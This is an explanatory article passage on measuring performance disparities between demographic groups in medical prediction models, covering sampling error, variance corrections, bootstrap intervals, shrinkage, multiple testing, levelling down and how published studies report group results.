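
The combined loss of ethnic groups B to E is 0.050 above group A's, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.079. The difference remains significant under Scheffé's method, which accounts for every way of combining the groups after seeing the data. There is good evidence that the model's loss is higher for people outside group A, but not enough to identify which of the four smaller groups are affected.

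Searching through many possible groups makes it more likely that some will show a large gap because of sampling error alone. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searches for patient characteristics associated with poor predictions and uses them to form groups. It recommends re-estimating each group's disparity on independent data and checking whether the pattern persists as the analyst excludes more of the smallest groups.

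### Why raw gaps can't be compared between attributes

If every group had the same true loss, the measured losses would still differ, and the average size of the gap between two groups would be $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the gap's standard error. This is about 0.010 for women and men, and 0.048 for ethnic groups A and E. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of the five ethnic groups' losses must therefore be at least 0.048, and is about 0.08.

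An evaluator who compared these figures would conclude that the model's disparity was eight times as large for ethnicity as for sex, although neither disparity existed. The worst-group loss has the same problem. In the invented data, it was higher for ethnicity than for age because of group E, whose loss has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.53.

The upward bias shrinks as the true gap grows relative to its standard error. With 5,000 people in each group, a true gap of 0.005 would give an average measured gap of about 0.010, while a true gap of 0.020 would give an average of 0.0205.

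Lum and colleagues showed that this bias affects all the common summary measures of disparity. For the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the mean, they proved it with Jensen's inequality. The average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, because positive and negative errors can't cancel once the signs are gone. For the variance, they derived the exact size of the bias. If $\mu_g$ is a group's true result, $Y_g$ the measured one and $\sigma_g$ its standard error, then

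$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y)\right] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and the variance divides by $K-1$. On average, the measured variance is too high by the mean squared standard error.

In simulations, the other measures were all too high on average: the difference and ratio between the highest and lowest accuracy, the largest and mean deviations, the variance, and generalised entropy. The simulations divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, with true accuracies evenly spaced between a lower limit and 0.9. In one setting, the lower limit was also 0.9, so all groups had the same true accuracy. Each group's correct and incorrect predictions were simulated 1,000 times. The bias grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller.

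In their example, a company wants to know whether a text classifier has a larger disparity by age or by language. If there are 15 age groups and 40 languages, all these measures will tend to be higher for language even if the true disparities are the same. They add that the number of groups isn't always a good guide to the size of this bias, since a few groups of very unequal size can produce more bias than many groups of equal size. The ethnic groups in the invented data have this problem because group E is so small.

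### Correcting the variance

Since the size of the bias in the variance is known, an evaluator can subtract it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \hat\sigma_g^2$$

where $\hat\sigma_g$ is the estimated standard error. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used a version of it. It can be negative, in which case Lum and colleagues replace it with zero. The table applies it to the invented data.

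| | Sex | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured variance | 0.00020 | 0.02000 | 0.00188 |
| Expected from sampling error | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00116 |
| Corrected variance | 0.00013 | 0.01993 | 0.00072 |
| Square root of corrected variance | 0.011 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

Sampling error accounts for 62% of the measured variance between ethnic groups, 36% of the variance between women and men, and less than 1% of the variance between age groups. With sampling error removed, age still has by far the largest disparity. Ethnicity still has a larger disparity than sex, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures.

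### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

The corrected variance is a single estimate without an interval. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrapping, the obvious way to get one, produces badly wrong intervals.

Take one of their simulations, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group. The true variance between groups is zero. Sampling error gives each measured accuracy a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2/50$, or 0.0032. A bootstrap sample starts from these measured accuracies, which already contain sampling error, and resampling adds a second helping of about the same size. The total is

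$$\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n} - \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2}$$

which is 0.0063 here. The ordinary correction removes only about 0.0032, so the bootstrap results centre on roughly 0.003 instead of zero.

The **double correction** removes both parts. For each bootstrap sample, the evaluator calculates the variance between groups and subtracts the average of the expression above, using each group's accuracy in that sample for $\mu$.

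Lum and colleagues tested the three methods on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true accuracies were either all 0.8 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
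| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was equally accurate for every group, the uncorrected intervals never included the true disparity of zero, so anyone relying on them would have found a disparity every time. The double correction works well in all four settings, but each has 100 groups, far more than most evaluators compare.

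They then applied the method to the Adult data set, which contains 48,842 US census records from 1994. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the records. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and the oldest of eight age groups made up 0.1%, or about 15. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model identifies, the uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it.

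The uncorrected analysis would thus have reported a disparity with great confidence, even though the data were consistent with both equality and a substantial disparity. The true positive rate uses only the high earners in each group, so some of the estimates must depend on very few people.

### Pooling information between groups

A small group's estimate can improve if it borrows information from the others. The standard method is **shrinkage**, which moves each group's measured loss towards a value predicted from all the groups:

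$$\text{estimate}_g = \gamma_g L_g + (1-\gamma_g)\,m_g \qquad\text{with}\qquad \gamma_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}(L_g)^2}$$

Here $m_g$ is the predicted value and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true losses around it. In the simplest version, $m_g$ is an average of all the groups' losses. If $\tau^2$ is the corrected variance of 0.00072, group A's estimate keeps 94% of its distance from that average and group E's keeps only 17%. The estimates become 0.292 and 0.340, and the gap between them falls from 0.120 to 0.048.

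An evaluator should be cautious about such a large change. Five groups are too few to estimate $\tau^2$ well, and if the model really does perform badly on group E, shrinkage will hide much of the problem.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from 932 graded answers, about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with the true figures from all 9,324 questions. Shrinking the estimates towards a common average barely improved them. The typical error was 0.082 without pooling and 0.059 with their best method. Most of that improvement came from using extra information, especially earlier models' results on the same questions, to find a better value to shrink towards.

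In a second test, Kawano and colleagues estimated users' satisfaction with chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. Pooling reduced the average interval width from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of categories with the least precise estimates. The best pooling model varied between data sets, so they recommend checking the choice by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Their categories were types of task and conversation. For demographic groups, useful extra information may be harder to find, and an evaluator would need to explain why one group's results should inform another's.

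### Tests that allow for many groups

Many audits flag any disparity above a fixed threshold, whatever the group's size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a statistical test. The test compares the share of a group that receives a favourable decision with the share among everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, it is a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it is a Bayesian test, which combines the counts with a neutral starting assumption and works for groups of any size. The same approach covers error rates and ratios of rates, but not log loss, because it requires countable outcomes.

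In 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data into training and test sets, a threshold of 0.1 indicated unfairness for one small group about half the time, but the statistical test never found enough evidence of it. In the Adult data, one large group's disparity was below the threshold but statistically significant.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small to show a significant disadvantage. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of 10 needs at least six unfavourable decisions to show one. If 50% are unfavourable, it needs at least nine. If 90% are unfavourable, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even if every member receives an unfavourable decision. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses their intervals in a summary measure that averages a "significant excess" over all the groups, so each group's uncertainty affects the result.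 A group without a significant result may still have a real disparity, so it helps to report the smallest disparity the test could reliably have detected. For groups A and E, a true gap would have to be about 0.17 for an ordinary test to detect it 80% of the time.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a plausible list of European attributes, including 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, combines into 2,592 groups. Even if a model treated all of them equally, separate tests at the 5% level would flag about 130. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, flagged five subgroups without adjusting for the number of subgroups it examined, though the researchers call these results exploratory.

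*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common way to do this, requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. In the invented data, groups B, C and E each have a significantly higher loss than group A in separate tests at the 5% level, but none of these differences is significant after this adjustment.

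The adjustment works only if the underlying tests are accurate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined it with four tests in simulations of 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. Two of the four tests still produced far too many false alarms.

In *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) use one margin of error for all groups. They resample people, keeping each person's attempts together because one person's errors tend to be related, and record the largest change in any group's error rate. After many repetitions, they set the margin so that chance alone would rarely produce a larger change. In photographs of 13,160 people, the overall false non-match rate was 3.0% and the margin was 0.9 percentage points. The rates for White people (5.3%) and women (5.7%) exceeded the overall rate by more than that.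 The smallest groups largely determine the margin, so real differences between larger groups can fall within it.

Their simulations also show that sampling error can make ratios unreliable. With 400 people, ten attempts each and an error rate of 2.5%, dividing people into six categories instead of three raised the 95% margin for differences from 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The margin for ratios rose from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 290, even though the six categories averaged about 17 errors each. With 1,200 people in six categories, the margin for ratios was a factor of 2.5.

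All these tests treat groups as equal until the data show otherwise, which favours the developer when data are scarce. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the optimist's approach and contrast it with a pessimist's, which assumes a problem until the data show that performance is good enough for every group. They apply both approaches to a minimum standard of performance rather than to equality. If the standard is a log loss of at most 0.36, and we ignore the adjustment for multiple tests, all five ethnic groups pass the optimist's test, including group E with its loss of 0.410, but only group A passes the pessimist's. The pessimist's approach gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, and it is safer where a mistake could do serious harm.

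### Larger samples

The most direct way to reduce sampling error is to test more people from the small groups. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1 for measures such as accuracy. In their example of a model for patients with COVID-19, this requires 385 people for accuracy and 933 for the share of negative predictions that are correct. These totals are for a whole study, so an evaluator who wants the same precision for every group needs roughly that many people in each.

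For a mean loss, the number of people needed is

$$n_g = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.96 \times s_g}{\text{width}}\right)^2$$

If losses within a group have a standard deviation of 0.6, estimating the group's average loss with a confidence interval 0.1 wide takes about 550 people. Estimating the gap between groups A and E to within 0.05 takes about 600 people from group E. Recruiting them directly from the group takes far fewer people than recruiting at random from the whole population, which would require a test set of about 56,000. The test set then no longer reflects the groups' population shares, so the evaluator has to weight each group's loss by its share when calculating the overall loss.

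A sample that is large enough overall may be too small to assess a small group. A random sample of 933 people would include only about nine members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* raises a related problem in developing models. Earlier sample size calculations are designed to limit overfitting and estimate the overall risk precisely, but researchers need more guidance on how many people are needed for precise and fair individual risk estimates.

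More data won't correct a biased sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected chatbot responses at about twice the rate of others, their estimates of satisfaction stayed wrong as the sample grew. The intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value less often.

### Minimum group sizes

Many evaluators leave small groups out. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring software lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. An auditor following that rule could drop group E from the invented data, which would reduce the largest ethnic gap from 0.120 to 0.060.

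A percentage is a poor criterion for excluding a group because precision depends on the number of people in it. In a sample of 100,000, a group that makes up 2% has 2,000 people, which is plenty, but in a sample of 500 it has only 10. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* excludes Asian people and several other groups because together they make up only 6% of the patients. A minimum count is easier to justify. *P-WIN deployment* omits groups with fewer than 10 events, and *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* merges racial categories with fewer than 20 patients into "Others".

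Either kind of limit can exclude the people most at risk, since a model may perform worst for groups that are rare in its data. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues make a similar objection to this weighting, because it lowers the standard for small groups. Collecting more data on a badly served group would also raise its share and could make the model fail a test it had passed, so developers would have a reason not to collect it.

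Publishing a small group's result with its size and interval is usually better than leaving the group out. For group E, that means reporting a loss of 0.41 for 100 people, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.53. When a group is too small for any useful estimate, *Identities are not Interchangeable* suggests qualitative evidence, which could include interviews with the people affected.

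## What does an average loss hide?

An average loss can stay almost the same while the loss for a small group rises sharply. Suppose group E's loss in the invented data set doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, which is worse than the loss of 0.693 from predicting 0.5 for everyone. The overall loss would rise only from 0.300 to 0.304, because group E contains 1% of the people. When only one group's loss changes, the overall loss changes by that change times the group's share of the population.

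A rise in group A's loss from 0.290 to 0.295 would have the same effect. If group A's loss instead fell to 0.284 while group E's doubled, the overall loss would drop to 0.2993, which a team looking only at the overall loss would record as a small improvement. With the standard deviation of 0.6 assumed earlier, the overall loss has a standard error of 0.006, so even a rise of 0.004 on a new test set could easily be chance.

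### Poor group results behind good overall ones

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used two measures to test a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Higher is better for both. The **AUC** is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The **precision-recall area** summarises, across all cut-offs, the share of patients scoring above the cut-off who died.

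| Patients | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The precision-recall area for Black patients is much lower than the overall figure, but part of that difference comes from prevalence. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the death rate, which was 9% for Black patients and 13% overall, and both results are about five times that baseline. The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, and it differs by only 0.03. Still, the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients in a bootstrap test, which is some evidence of a real disparity.

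Roller and colleagues also looked at patients with no recorded age, whom a breakdown by age would normally leave out. A second model, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall but only 67% among these patients. However, a manual check suggested that about 30% of the labels for this task were wrong.

The differences between age groups were larger in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025). Rafferty and Rajan trained models to recognise five conditions, or the absence of any finding, on chest X-rays. The table shows each model's average AUC over these six labels on other patients from the same data set.

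| Data set | Everyone | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.597 | 0.883 | 0.746 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.612 |
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.824 |

PadChest has the best overall result, but its model did poorly for people under 40, scoring 0.682. Only 6.3% of the roughly 20,800 images show people in that age group, and a tenth of all images were used for testing, which leaves about 130 test images of people under 40. The whole data set has just 48 images of collapsed lungs, although that condition counts for a sixth of the average. The exact score is therefore unreliable, but models did best for the middle age group in all three data sets.

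### Why the overall AUC isn't an average of group AUCs

Unlike the overall loss, the overall AUC is not a size-weighted average of the groups' results, because it also includes comparisons between people from different groups. In PadChest, weighting the three age groups' AUCs by their shares of the images gives an average of about 0.859, far below the overall AUC of 0.944.

The earlier model predicted 0.05 for everyone in one group and 0.30 for everyone in another. It can't distinguish between members of the same group, so the AUC within each group is 0.5. But if the groups are equal in size, the overall AUC is 0.72, because people with the outcome are mostly in the second group, which the model scores higher.

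The overall AUC can also be lower than the AUC within every group. Suppose a model ranks people perfectly within each of two groups of equal size and prevalence, but gives every member of one group a higher score than any member of the other. Both group AUCs are 1, but the overall AUC is 0.75.

A model can thus raise its overall AUC by learning which groups have the outcome more often. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues studied a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They removed some images so that age and the condition were more strongly related. The average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but the model's error rates varied far more with age.

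### What a median split hides

A group's average can conceal differences just as the overall average does. In the invented data set, the older half's loss is 0.40 and the younger half's is 0.20. At least three quite different patterns would produce these figures:

- **A jump at the median.** Everyone below it has an expected loss of 0.20, and everyone else has one of 0.40.
- **A steady rise.** Ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the expected loss rises in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.50.
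- **A problem among the oldest.** In the older half, 4,500 people have an average loss of 0.35, and the 500 people over 80 have one of 0.85.

These patterns call for different responses. Developers might look for missing information about people over 80 in the third case, but doing so would make little sense in the first. In the second case, the median has no special importance. If the median age is 50, people aged 49 and 51 have expected losses of 0.293 and 0.307, although the split puts them in groups whose average losses differ by a factor of two.

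Narrower age bands can distinguish these patterns. Under the steady rise, six ten-year bands would have losses of about 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.47. These estimates are less precise than those for the two halves, but 500 people are more than enough to detect a difference as large as 0.50.

A median split would work badly for PadChest. More than half of its patients are over 65, so the younger half would combine the under-40s, for whom the model did worst, with everyone aged 40 to 64, for whom it did best.

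Another option is to estimate the loss as a smooth function of age, without dividing people into groups. Brown and colleagues used logistic regression to do this for error rates. They modelled how the chance of detecting a condition changed with age among patients who had it, and how the chance of a false alarm changed with age among patients who didn't. Their summary measure, separation, is the average of the absolute values of the two slopes.

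A separation of 0.02 per year is a logistic slope that multiplies the odds by 1.22 per decade. They interpret this as a 22% change in performance, but the detection rate can change much less than the odds. If the model detects a condition in 80% of patients at one age, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.22 gives a detection rate of 83% for patients ten years older, an increase of 3 percentage points. For rare errors, the odds and the rate change by nearly the same percentage.

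A single slope also misses any pattern that reverses direction. If a model fails to detect a condition in 20% of patients aged 30, 10% of those aged 55 and 20% of those aged 80, with equal numbers at each age, the slope is zero. The PadChest model had this kind of pattern, doing worse at both ends of the age range. A flexible curve or age bands would reveal it. For log loss, an evaluator can plot each person's loss against age and fit a curve.

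### What one attribute at a time hides

The invented data set gives separate averages for women and men and for the two age groups. Suppose each combination of sex and age has 2,500 people. Both columns of losses below fit those averages.

| | People | Similar sex gap at every age | Sex gap reverses with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 2,500 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Younger men | 2,500 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
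| Older women | 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Older men | 2,500 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Largest gap | | 0.22 | 0.38 |

In both cases, the average loss is 0.29 for women, 0.31 for men, 0.20 for the younger half and 0.40 for the older half. But in the last column, the loss is 0.20 higher for men among younger people and 0.16 higher for women among older people. These differences almost cancel, so the overall gap between the sexes is only 0.02. Older women have the highest loss of any group, even though women as a whole have a lower loss than men.

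The published averages limit the possibilities only loosely. Any solution has the form

$$0.19 - d, \quad 0.21 + d, \quad 0.39 + d, \quad 0.41 - d$$

for the four rows of the table, in order. The first column has $d = 0$, and the second has $d = 0.09$. Since log loss can't be negative, $d$ must be between −0.21 and 0.19, so older women's loss could be anything from 0.18 to 0.58. Only a breakdown by both attributes can show where it is.

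The area under the precision-recall curve for Roller and colleagues' mortality model was 0.57 for women and 0.45 for Black patients, but 0.36 for Black women. Without the death rate among Black women, it isn't clear how much of their lower score comes from prevalence.

Adding ethnicity would split group E's 100 people into four groups of about 25, and the average loss for each would be very noisy. An evaluator can still examine combinations with more people, such as the four discussed earlier.

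### Averaging over training runs

Training usually involves chance, for example in the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples, so training the same type of model twice produces two different models. Researchers therefore often average their results over several runs. If women's loss minus men's is +0.02 in one run and −0.02 in another, the average difference is 0, but the average absolute difference is 0.02.

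The signed average measures whether the training method tends to favour one sex, while the absolute average measures how large a gap to expect from a single model, whichever sex it favours. A hospital that uses one of these models needs to know that model's loss for each sex, because its patients' predictions come from that model alone.

Researchers can switch from one average to the other without noticing. They get the signed result, 0, if they average each group's loss over the runs and then subtract, but 0.02 if they calculate the absolute gap for each run and then average. The absolute gaps in this example also have a standard deviation of zero, so the result looks stable even though the runs favoured different sexes.

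Worst-group loss has the same problem. Suppose group D's loss is 0.35 in one run and 0.41 in the next, while group E's is 0.41 and then 0.35. The worst-group loss is 0.41 in both runs, but each group's average loss over the two runs is 0.38.

Results can differ substantially between training runs. Brown and colleagues trained five versions of a skin-condition model with different random seeds, and their separation values for acne ranged from 0.058 to 0.076. In their chest X-ray tests, results varied more between trained models than between resampled test sets. However, testing more runs doesn't remove the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same people.

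### When a smaller gap helps nobody

Suppose developers announce that they cut the age gap from 0.20 to 0.10 but don't publish the group losses. Any of the four new models below would fit the announcement.

| | Younger half | Older half | Overall loss | Loss gap | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Both halves improve | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
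| Only the older half improves | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Only the younger half gets worse | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Both halves get worse | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

Closing the gap by making the younger half worse off is called **levelling down**. Older people gain nothing from it, and in the last row they are worse off too. All four new models have the same gap, and the model that is worst for everybody has the lowest ratio.

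*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) cites earlier research on large image models in which methods for equalising performance usually worked by harming the better-served group, and often harmed both groups. Such levelling down isn't inevitable. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages of patients with and without fluid around the lungs, the error rates depended less on age and the average AUC barely changed, at 0.883. They also found versions of a model for detecting enlarged hearts that were fairer between Black and White patients and performed just as well overall.

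The main argument against levelling down is that it harms some people without helping anyone. Developers who do it should therefore have to justify the harm, which they can't do if they have measured only the gap. The proposed alternative is to "level up" by limiting the error or harm that any group may face and improving the model until every group is within the limit. Of the four new models, only the two that help older people meet a log loss limit of 0.36. However, such a limit doesn't restrict disparities between groups that are all within it, and it may be impossible to meet for a group whose outcomes are very hard to predict.

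### Can equality matter in itself?

Some philosophers reply that equality has value even when it benefits nobody. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) treats equality as part of fairness, because it seems unfair for some people to be worse off than others when they did nothing to cause or deserve it. Temkin also questions an assumption that some see behind the levelling-down objection, roughly that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

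This doesn't commit Temkin to recommending a levelled-down model. Temkin holds that any reasonable egalitarian also values other things, some of which may matter more than equality, so levelling down could make an outcome fairer but worse overall. Temkin's argument is about how well people fare, so it applies to a loss gap only as far as prediction errors affect people's lives. Another reply is that a commitment to equality needn't favour levelling down at all, because it can include a preference for everyone doing well over everyone doing badly.

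Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still restricts egalitarians who also value things other than equality. Under one measure of how bad inequality is, the objection leaves very little room for inequality to count in the overall evaluation.

Such a restriction can arise when an evaluator scores each model by adding its overall loss to $w$ times the gap and prefers the lowest total. Raising the younger half's loss from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.05 to the overall loss and reduces the gap by 0.10. If $w$ is above 0.5, the total falls, so the evaluator prefers a model that is worse for younger people and no better for older people. If the better-served group were only 10% of the population, this would happen at any $w$ above 0.1. Developers who add a gap penalty to the training loss face the same risk.

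The choice of measure also depends on how the model is used. Zong and colleagues suggest prioritizing the gap between groups when they compete for a limited resource, such as intensive-care beds, and the model's performance on the worst-served group in diagnosis. This is sensible, since giving one patient a bed can leave another without one, while diagnosing a patient accurately doesn't usually take anything from others.

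### Overall, worst-group and gap figures together

MEDFAIR is a benchmark that compares 11 training methods, most of them intended to reduce bias, on ten sets of medical images. Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models for it. Their main results are the overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served group, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, each given as an average and standard deviation over three runs. For two groups of equal size, the same three figures calculated for loss instead of AUC would distinguish all the models in the levelling-down table.

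Zong and colleagues noticed that some methods consistently improved the AUC of every group but could also widen the gap between groups. A reader who saw only the gap would have thought these methods made the model worse. But no method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures.

Changing how the final model is chosen from ordinarily trained versions did help the worst-served group. Developers usually train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result, which tends to favour the majority. Zong and colleagues also tried ruling out any version if another was better for one group and no worse for any other, then keeping the remaining version with the highest worst-group AUC. This significantly improved the worst-group AUC compared with the usual rule, without significantly reducing the overall AUC.

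But the three figures don't identify the worst-served group. If groups D and E in the invented data set swapped losses, the worst-group loss would still be 0.41 and the largest gap 0.12. The overall loss would rise by only 0.001, although the worst-served group would now contain 300 people instead of 100.

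## What do researchers report, and what should a report contain?

Six medical AI papers from 2025 and 2026, which are not a representative sample, illustrate how much the reporting of group results varies. The model in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) predict whether people in treatment for opioid addiction will drop out early or stay for more than 180 days. In *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025) estimate when people with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia.

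The other three papers use images. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) tests models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans. The model in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. *OphMAE* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects eye diseases from retinal scans.

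| Paper | Groups and sizes | Comparison | Uncertainty | Small categories | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* | 62,285 admissions in five ethnic groups (1,966 to 41,364), five age bands, two sexes and four insurance types | Largest difference | Interval for all patients, none for groups | An "Other/Unknown" category of 4,119 | 0.05 for AUC, 0.10 for the miss rate |
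| Wang and colleagues | 309,011 treatment episodes of White patients and 57,814 of Black patients; also ethnicity, age and sex | Lowest rate divided by highest, and differences | Standard deviation over ten runs | Seven of nine racial categories excluded | None |
| Moayedikia and colleagues | 1,005 women, 952 men; 923 people aged 70 or under, 1,034 older; 699 below median education, 1,258 at or above it | Differences, from the overall result and between groups | None for groups | No comparison by ethnicity | 0.05 |
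| Parikh and colleagues | Three age groups of 349, 754 and 400, cut to 349 each for the main tests | Differences and ratios | Standard deviations and a significance test | None | Four-fifths rule |
| *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* | 569 men, 372 women; 678 White, 98 "Others", 165 not reported; also a second data set of 416 people | Best minus worst | Intervals over 20 trained models for the main results | Racial categories under 20 merged | None |
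| Chang and colleagues | 3,704 women, 2,526 men; 3,641 White and 1,691 Black patients; two age bands | Ratio of one chosen group to another | None for the ratios | Hispanic patients, other ethnic categories and two age bands left out | None |

None of the six gives a log loss for any group. The readmission results include a Brier score for each model, but only for all patients together.

All six papers give group sizes, but not always the sizes that determine how precise the results are. In the main lung cancer data set, 98 of 941 patients are in the "Others" category, but the test set has only 189 patients. If the researchers split the data at random, about 20 of those are in "Others", so one patient changes that category's accuracy by about five percentage points. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports that a new method reduced the accuracy gap between racial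 categories in this data set by 38%. The main text doesn't state the size of the gap, so readers can't tell how many patients the 38% represents.

Adding up the group sizes can also show whether any admissions were left out of a grouping. The readmission groups sum to 62,285 for ethnicity, age and sex, but to 62,240 for insurance, so 45 admissions have no insurance category.

Wang and colleagues' best model wrongly predicted early dropout more often for Black patients than for White patients, by 27 percentage points. They tested on about 110,000 episodes, so the standard error of that difference is below one point if the episodes are independent. Variation between training runs is different from sampling error, but the distinction hardly matters for this result.

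In the breast tumour study, the model's Dice score averaged 0.730 for the youngest patients and 0.770 for the oldest. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline overlaps with a reference outline. Readers can use the group sizes and standard deviations to calculate a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.071 for the gap of 0.040. When Parikh and colleagues replaced the experts' reference outlines with ones from an automated tool, the gap rose to 0.056, although the model was the same. The automated outlines were worse for younger patients. A report should therefore state who or what produced the labels.

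Ratios published alone are easy to misread. Chang and colleagues divide Black patients' false positive rate by White patients' rate and get 0.35 for macular degeneration, 1.04 for macular holes and 1.72 for glaucoma. The largest disparity is for macular degeneration, where White patients' rate is 2.9 times Black patients' rate, and the two rates are almost equal for macular holes. Yet in their discussion, the researchers name macular holes and glaucoma as the largest departures from equality. Always dividing the higher rate by the lower would have prevented this mistake.

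For some diseases, the rate for people aged 75 and over is more than four times the rate for those aged 45 to 64, but a ratio of four could mean 2% against 0.5% or 40% against 10%. Reports can also cause confusion about whether higher values are better. Wang and colleagues describe higher values as better in captions under charts of false positive rates, although a false positive is an error.

### Where a tolerance of 0.05 comes from

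The 0.05 limit seems to be a convention. Moayedikia and colleagues call it commonly adopted but cite no source, and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* gives no reason for either of its limits. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is also 0.05, but it concerns the risk of a false alarm, not how large a gap people should accept.

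The readmission model met both limits in every comparison. Its largest AUC gap was 0.030, between 1,737 admissions with "Other" insurance and 11,213 covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. If both groups are assumed to have the overall readmission rate of 18%, a standard formula for the AUC's standard error gives a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.07 for the gap. The true gap could therefore be above the limit. Researchers can conclude that a gap is within a limit only if the whole interval is within it.

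The model passed although it missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in every group. The limit of 0.10 on the difference in miss rates between groups is generous. If Black patients were readmitted at the overall rate, about 2,000 of their 11,299 admissions would have led to a readmission. The model could have missed 200 more of those readmissions than it would at another group's miss rate and still passed.

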